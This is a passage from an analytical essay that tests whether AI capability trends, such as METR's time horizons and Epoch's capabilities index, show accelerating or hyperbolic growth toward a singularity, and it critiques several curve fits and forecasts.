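| Each doubling 10% shorter | 7, 6.3, 5.7, 5.1, 4.6, 4.1 | A line that keeps steepening | After 70 months |

A single bend could mean that people found a better way to train AI models and progress then continued at the new pace. A finite-time singularity requires doubling times to keep shrinking, and to shrink fast enough that they add up to a finite total.

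The last two patterns are hard to tell apart in a short record. In the table, both take about 33 months to complete six doublings, and they are never more than about two months apart along the way. They diverge over the next six doublings, which take 24 months after a single change of pace but only 17 months if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last.

### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the best-known record of this kind. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has AI models attempt the same tasks. To find a model's time horizon, it fits the curve

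p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person a time t, and β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. It measures how hard the tasks are. The models themselves usually finish several times faster than people. When GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time.

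In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the models' time horizons. Their doubling time depends heavily on which models the calculation includes.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Later readings in 2026, including one by the UK AI Security Institute for the 80 percent horizon, come to about four months.

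The doubling times get shorter down the table, as they would if each doubling were faster than the last. But the periods overlap, and a series with a single bend would show the same pattern, because later starting dates leave out more of the slow part. The last row also leaves out a pause in 2023, when the horizon was 3.5 minutes for the March version of GPT-4 and 3.6 minutes for the November version.

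Periods that don't overlap make a fairer test. The next table uses METR's January estimates.

| Period | Horizon, in minutes | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to its November 2023 version | 3.5 to 3.6 | Almost no growth |
| To Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 3.6 to 60 | 117 |
| To GPT-5 (August 2025) | 60 to 214 | 89 |
| To Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 214 to 320 | 188 |

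The doubling time falls and then rises, so these figures show no steady acceleration. They don't rule one out either, because METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The last doubling time would be 62 days at the top of that range, while the horizon would have fallen at the bottom.

In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had made the fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed older ones less. Its effect on the trend is small. Lowering the last model's horizon by 20 percent removes about a third of a doubling. Over the year and a half from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, that would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to about 94.

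Other choices matter more for the strongest models, which are near the end of the task suite. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026. When METR recalculated it as though the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to nine hours, because the few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and moved the point where it crosses 50 percent to longer tasks. On METR's private tasks alone, the horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes. The largest uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite, and it is often a factor of two in either direction. With a doubling time of four months, a twofold error puts a model four months ahead of or behind its true place on the trend. This hardly affects a trend over seven years, but it can create or hide a bend in the latest year.

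The suite also has no tasks that would take a person more than 30 hours. METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relies on estimates for the others. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The website Globaia puts the longest horizon at roughly 17 hours in April 2026. METR's series therefore can't show whether progress has sped up since then, even if the speedup were explosive.

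### Epoch's index and how to find a bend

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, so it depends less on any single set of tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. In METR's series, Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40 percent in October 2024, which would cut a doubling time of seven months to five. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year.

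To look for a bend, Epoch AI compares a single straight line with a pair of lines that meet at the best-fitting date. A pair always fits at least as well as one line, so the researchers use the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a curve for each extra number it needs:

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + m × ln n

Here n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of the squared errors, and m is how many numbers the fit estimates. The fit with the lower BIC is preferred. A bend adds two numbers to estimate, its date and the new slope. With 40 data points, the pair of lines is preferred only if its RSS is at least about 17 percent lower than the single line's.

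Epoch AI arranged the data in four ways and says its main conclusions held in all of them. One version gives every day a score by drawing straight lines between record-setting releases, so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress. But the days between releases add no new information. If four years of daily scores count as 1,460 data points, the criterion is too lenient and favors a bend that reduces the error by only 1 percent.

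This method can also find a sudden bend in a curve that steepens at a steady rate. The best-fitting pair of lines for such a curve always meets in the middle of the record, so the bend moves as the record gets longer. Epoch AI's scores ran from December 2021 to late 2025, which puts the middle around the end of 2023, only a few months before the bend Epoch reported. Epoch acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single break.

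The newer scores fit a single bend better than a steady acceleration. They rose by an average of 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. If the pace had kept rising steadily from 8 points a year to 15 and beyond, it should have averaged about 17 over that period.

A single bend also has a plausible cause in the rise of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before they answer. Their rise roughly coincides with the acceleration, and models without this training have improved by only 6 points a year since September 2024. However, the first reasoning models came out that September, five months after the bend, so they can't explain all of it. The two series are also weaker confirmation of each other than they seem, since both rely on tests that may favour the same kinds of skill.

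### Why the scale matters

METR's time horizon follows a straight line on a logarithmic plot, while Epoch's index follows one on an ordinary plot. Both could still reflect the same progress. If the index rises 14 points a year and the time horizon doubles every 131 days, each doubling corresponds to about 5 points on the index.

The index has no natural unit. Researchers calculate the scores that best explain which models pass which benchmarks, using a formula that links a model's ability to its chance of success. Replacing every score with 2^(score/5) would keep the models in the same order but turn the straight line into an exponential curve, which would seem to have a knee. The index can show a change of pace on its own scale, but it cannot show whether AI ability grows linearly, exponentially or hyperbolically.

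Time horizons have a natural unit, but doubling a time horizon may not always mean the same increase in task difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time a task doubles in length. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

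Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They estimated each model's ability directly, and after rescaling, their estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. So METR's chart may be a better record of models' ability than of the length of the tasks they can complete.

No one has yet measured how difficulty changes for tasks that take people weeks or months. If difficulty stopped rising beyond some task length, a model whose ability passed that level of difficulty would have an infinite time horizon, even if models had improved at a steady pace.

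### Hyperbolas fitted to the time horizons

In August 2025, soon after METR published its estimate for GPT-5, an analyst posted a set of hyperbolas fitted to METR's time horizons. Each had the same form as von Foerster's population curve, H = C/(t₀ − t)^q, with the horizon H in place of the population. The singularity date t₀ depended on the exponent q.

| q | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
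| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

With q = 3, the date is two days after von Foerster's. The analyst reported that the hyperbolas fitted better than an exponential, and preferred values of q up to 3, partly because physicists usually find small exponents in phase transitions. But the fit kept improving until q reached 40. This should have been a warning, because a hyperbola's percentage growth rate is q/(t₀ − t), and when q is large, the best-fitting t₀ is so far in the future that this rate hardly changes over the period of the data. The curve is then almost an exponential.

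Another reader then found an error in the comparison. The analyst had fitted the hyperbolas to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. In a fit to logarithms, a 10 percent error counts the same whether the horizon is a minute or an hour, while a fit to the raw numbers depends almost entirely on the longest horizons, which are also the most recent. The exponential therefore seemed to fit poorly only because the analyst had optimised it for a different measure of error from the one used in the comparison.

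When the reader fitted both curves to the raw horizons, the exponential had a total squared error of 0.107, against 0.209 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The exponential also fitted much better when the reader used logarithms, and the analyst accepted the correction. METR had already found that an exponential fits much better than a hyperbola or a straight line for models released up to March 2025. The earliest date predicted for infinite horizons was also wrong, since Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours three months after it.

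However, a double exponential also fits the data. It is almost indistinguishable from an exponential so far but predicts much faster growth. In February 2026, a more elaborate statistical comparison fitted four kinds of curve to METR's newer data, including one that levels off and two that steepen. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

### An S-curve whose midpoint has passed

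In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, so if the fit was right, growth should already have been slowing when they wrote. Scott Alexander put this Wharton forecast first in his list of premature predictions of a slowdown.

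The comparison has the same flaw as the first hyperbolic fits. The three researchers fitted the S-curve to the raw horizons and compared it with an exponential that METR had fitted to their logarithms. They acknowledge that this isn't fair and say they want to show that a plateau is plausible, not to forecast one. METR also objects that nobody can estimate an S-curve's ceiling reliably before growth visibly slows.

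Later models have exceeded the ceiling of an S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025. An S-curve levels off at twice its midpoint height. On METR's original suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes that August, so a curve passing between them at its midpoint would level off at about three to four and a half hours. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours on the same suite and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on the enlarged one. Even the lower figure for Opus 4.6, 7 hours 11 minutes, is well above the ceiling.

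A second model by Ge and colleagues is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI system's horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for basic abilities, with its midpoint in November 2024, and one for reasoning, with its midpoint in June 2026. The researchers prove that a product of staggered S-curves can look exponential for a while before it levels off, so growth would continue only if new breakthroughs kept arriving. Their forecast separates from METR's exponential only after about July 2026, and by then the best AI systems had reached the limit of what METR's suite can measure. Epoch's index shows no slowdown up to September 2026, but its data barely extend past July.

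### The shrinking doublings in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes superintelligent AI arriving within a few years. One of the two methods behind its timeline extrapolates the 80 percent time horizon to the point where AI can do the work of a programmer at an AI company far faster and more cheaply than a human. The forecasters gave about a 40 percent chance that this growth is exponential and about a 40 percent chance that it is "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the last.

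If the horizon starts at H₀ and the first doubling takes a time T, the second curve is

H = H₀ × (1 − 0.1t/T)^(−6.6)

This is a hyperbola with q = 6.6, and it reaches infinity when t = 10T. The forecasters' central estimate for T was 4.5 months, so the curve reaches infinity after 45 months. The next table compares it with a curve that has a constant doubling time of 4.5 months.

| Months after the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
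|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

A computational physicist who went through the forecast's code objected that its result comes from this assumption. The date when the horizon becomes infinite does not depend on how long the horizon is today or how long it must become. The first six or seven doublings take half of the 45 months, and the infinitely many that follow take the rest. When someone changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for the automated programmer was still in mid-2026.

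The date depends on the 10 percent figure. With 5 percent, the curve reaches infinity after 90 months, and with 15 percent, after 30. The forecasters originally kept this figure fixed in their simulations while varying many others, but they have since added uncertainty about it.

The forecasters gave reasons for expecting doubling times to shorten. One was that a person who can do a one-month project may need few new skills to do a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may require more. The physicist doubted that this holds for AI models, which learn from examples, because examples of long projects are much rarer. The forecasters also pointed to the faster growth since 2024, but a single bend would explain that equally well. They also argued that an AI better than any person should have an infinite time horizon, though they weren't sure, since even such an AI might fail more often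 on longer tasks.

These objections show that the forecasters had little evidence for the curve, but the curve could still turn out to be right. After a year, the two columns of the table differ by only about a fifth, much less than the uncertainty in METR's measurements. About a year after the start, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80 percent horizon of roughly an hour, which is below both columns, though METR found that other reasonable methods could double the 80 percent horizons of recent models.

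The forecast also includes a separate speed-up from AI that helps with research, so even its "exponential" version grows faster than an exponential. When the physicist ran this part of the model backwards, it implied that AI research was already about 66 percent faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants made this research only 3 to 30 percent faster.

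### A singularity on a Tuesday

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post by Cam Pedersen from February 2026, dates the singularity to 18 July 2034, with a countdown in milliseconds. Pedersen collected five series and looked for the date at which a hyperbola fitted each one best.

| Series | Best-fitting date |
|---|---|
| Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | None |
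| Tokens (pieces of text) per dollar | None |
| Time between major model releases | None |
| Share of code written by GitHub Copilot | None (only two data points) |
| Research papers on "emergent" AI behaviour in the past year | 2034 |

Pedersen fitted the curve k/(t₀ − t) + c to each series for a range of candidate dates t₀. As t₀ moves further away, this hyperbola becomes a straight line. For four of the series, the fit kept improving or stayed the same as t₀ moved away, so a line did at least as well as any hyperbola. Only the count of papers had a best date, and when Pedersen left it out, the calculated date jumped to the edge of the range he searched. After a reader found that three of the MMLU scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond, because MMLU had no influence on it.

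Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them is accelerating. The claim about machines is doubtful. He took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line there means exponential growth. MMLU scores can't exceed 100 percent, so they couldn't have gone to infinity however much the machines improved.

A more basic problem with the date is that Pedersen didn't test the paper count against an exponential. An exponential also curves upward, so his method can find a best date for it too. Over a short record, a hyperbola of his type matches an exponential most closely when t₀ is about three doubling times after the middle of the record. If the number of papers doubled every two years, the method would give a date about six years after the middle of whatever record he used. Someone who repeated the fit on a later record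 would therefore get a later date, just as the knee moves with the observer.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The doubling time can keep shrinking only if something keeps accelerating progress, and the usual candidate is AI that does AI research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. METR assessed the company's progress in October and, according to Globaia, estimated in a report dated 5 November that the pace of that progress had about doubled.

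The two findings need not conflict, because a company can also speed up by using more computing power or finding a better training method. METR's estimate is hard for outsiders to check because it relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and on models the company hasn't released. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached conclusions on it. Globaia reports that METR itself thinks the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

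Doubling the pace would cut a doubling time of four months to two. If progress then continued at that speed, the logarithmic plot would bend a second time, but there would still be no singularity. On a hyperbola, the pace doubles every time the time left before the singularity halves. Suppose the acceleration of April 2024 and the one that METR measured in October 2026 were two such doublings, two and a half years apart. The pace would have to double again by about January 2028, and the singularity would come in April 2029. These dates are an illustration, not a forecast, because they rest on only two points, one for the whole field and one for a single company. If the pace has not doubled again by early 2028, progress is not following this hyperbola.
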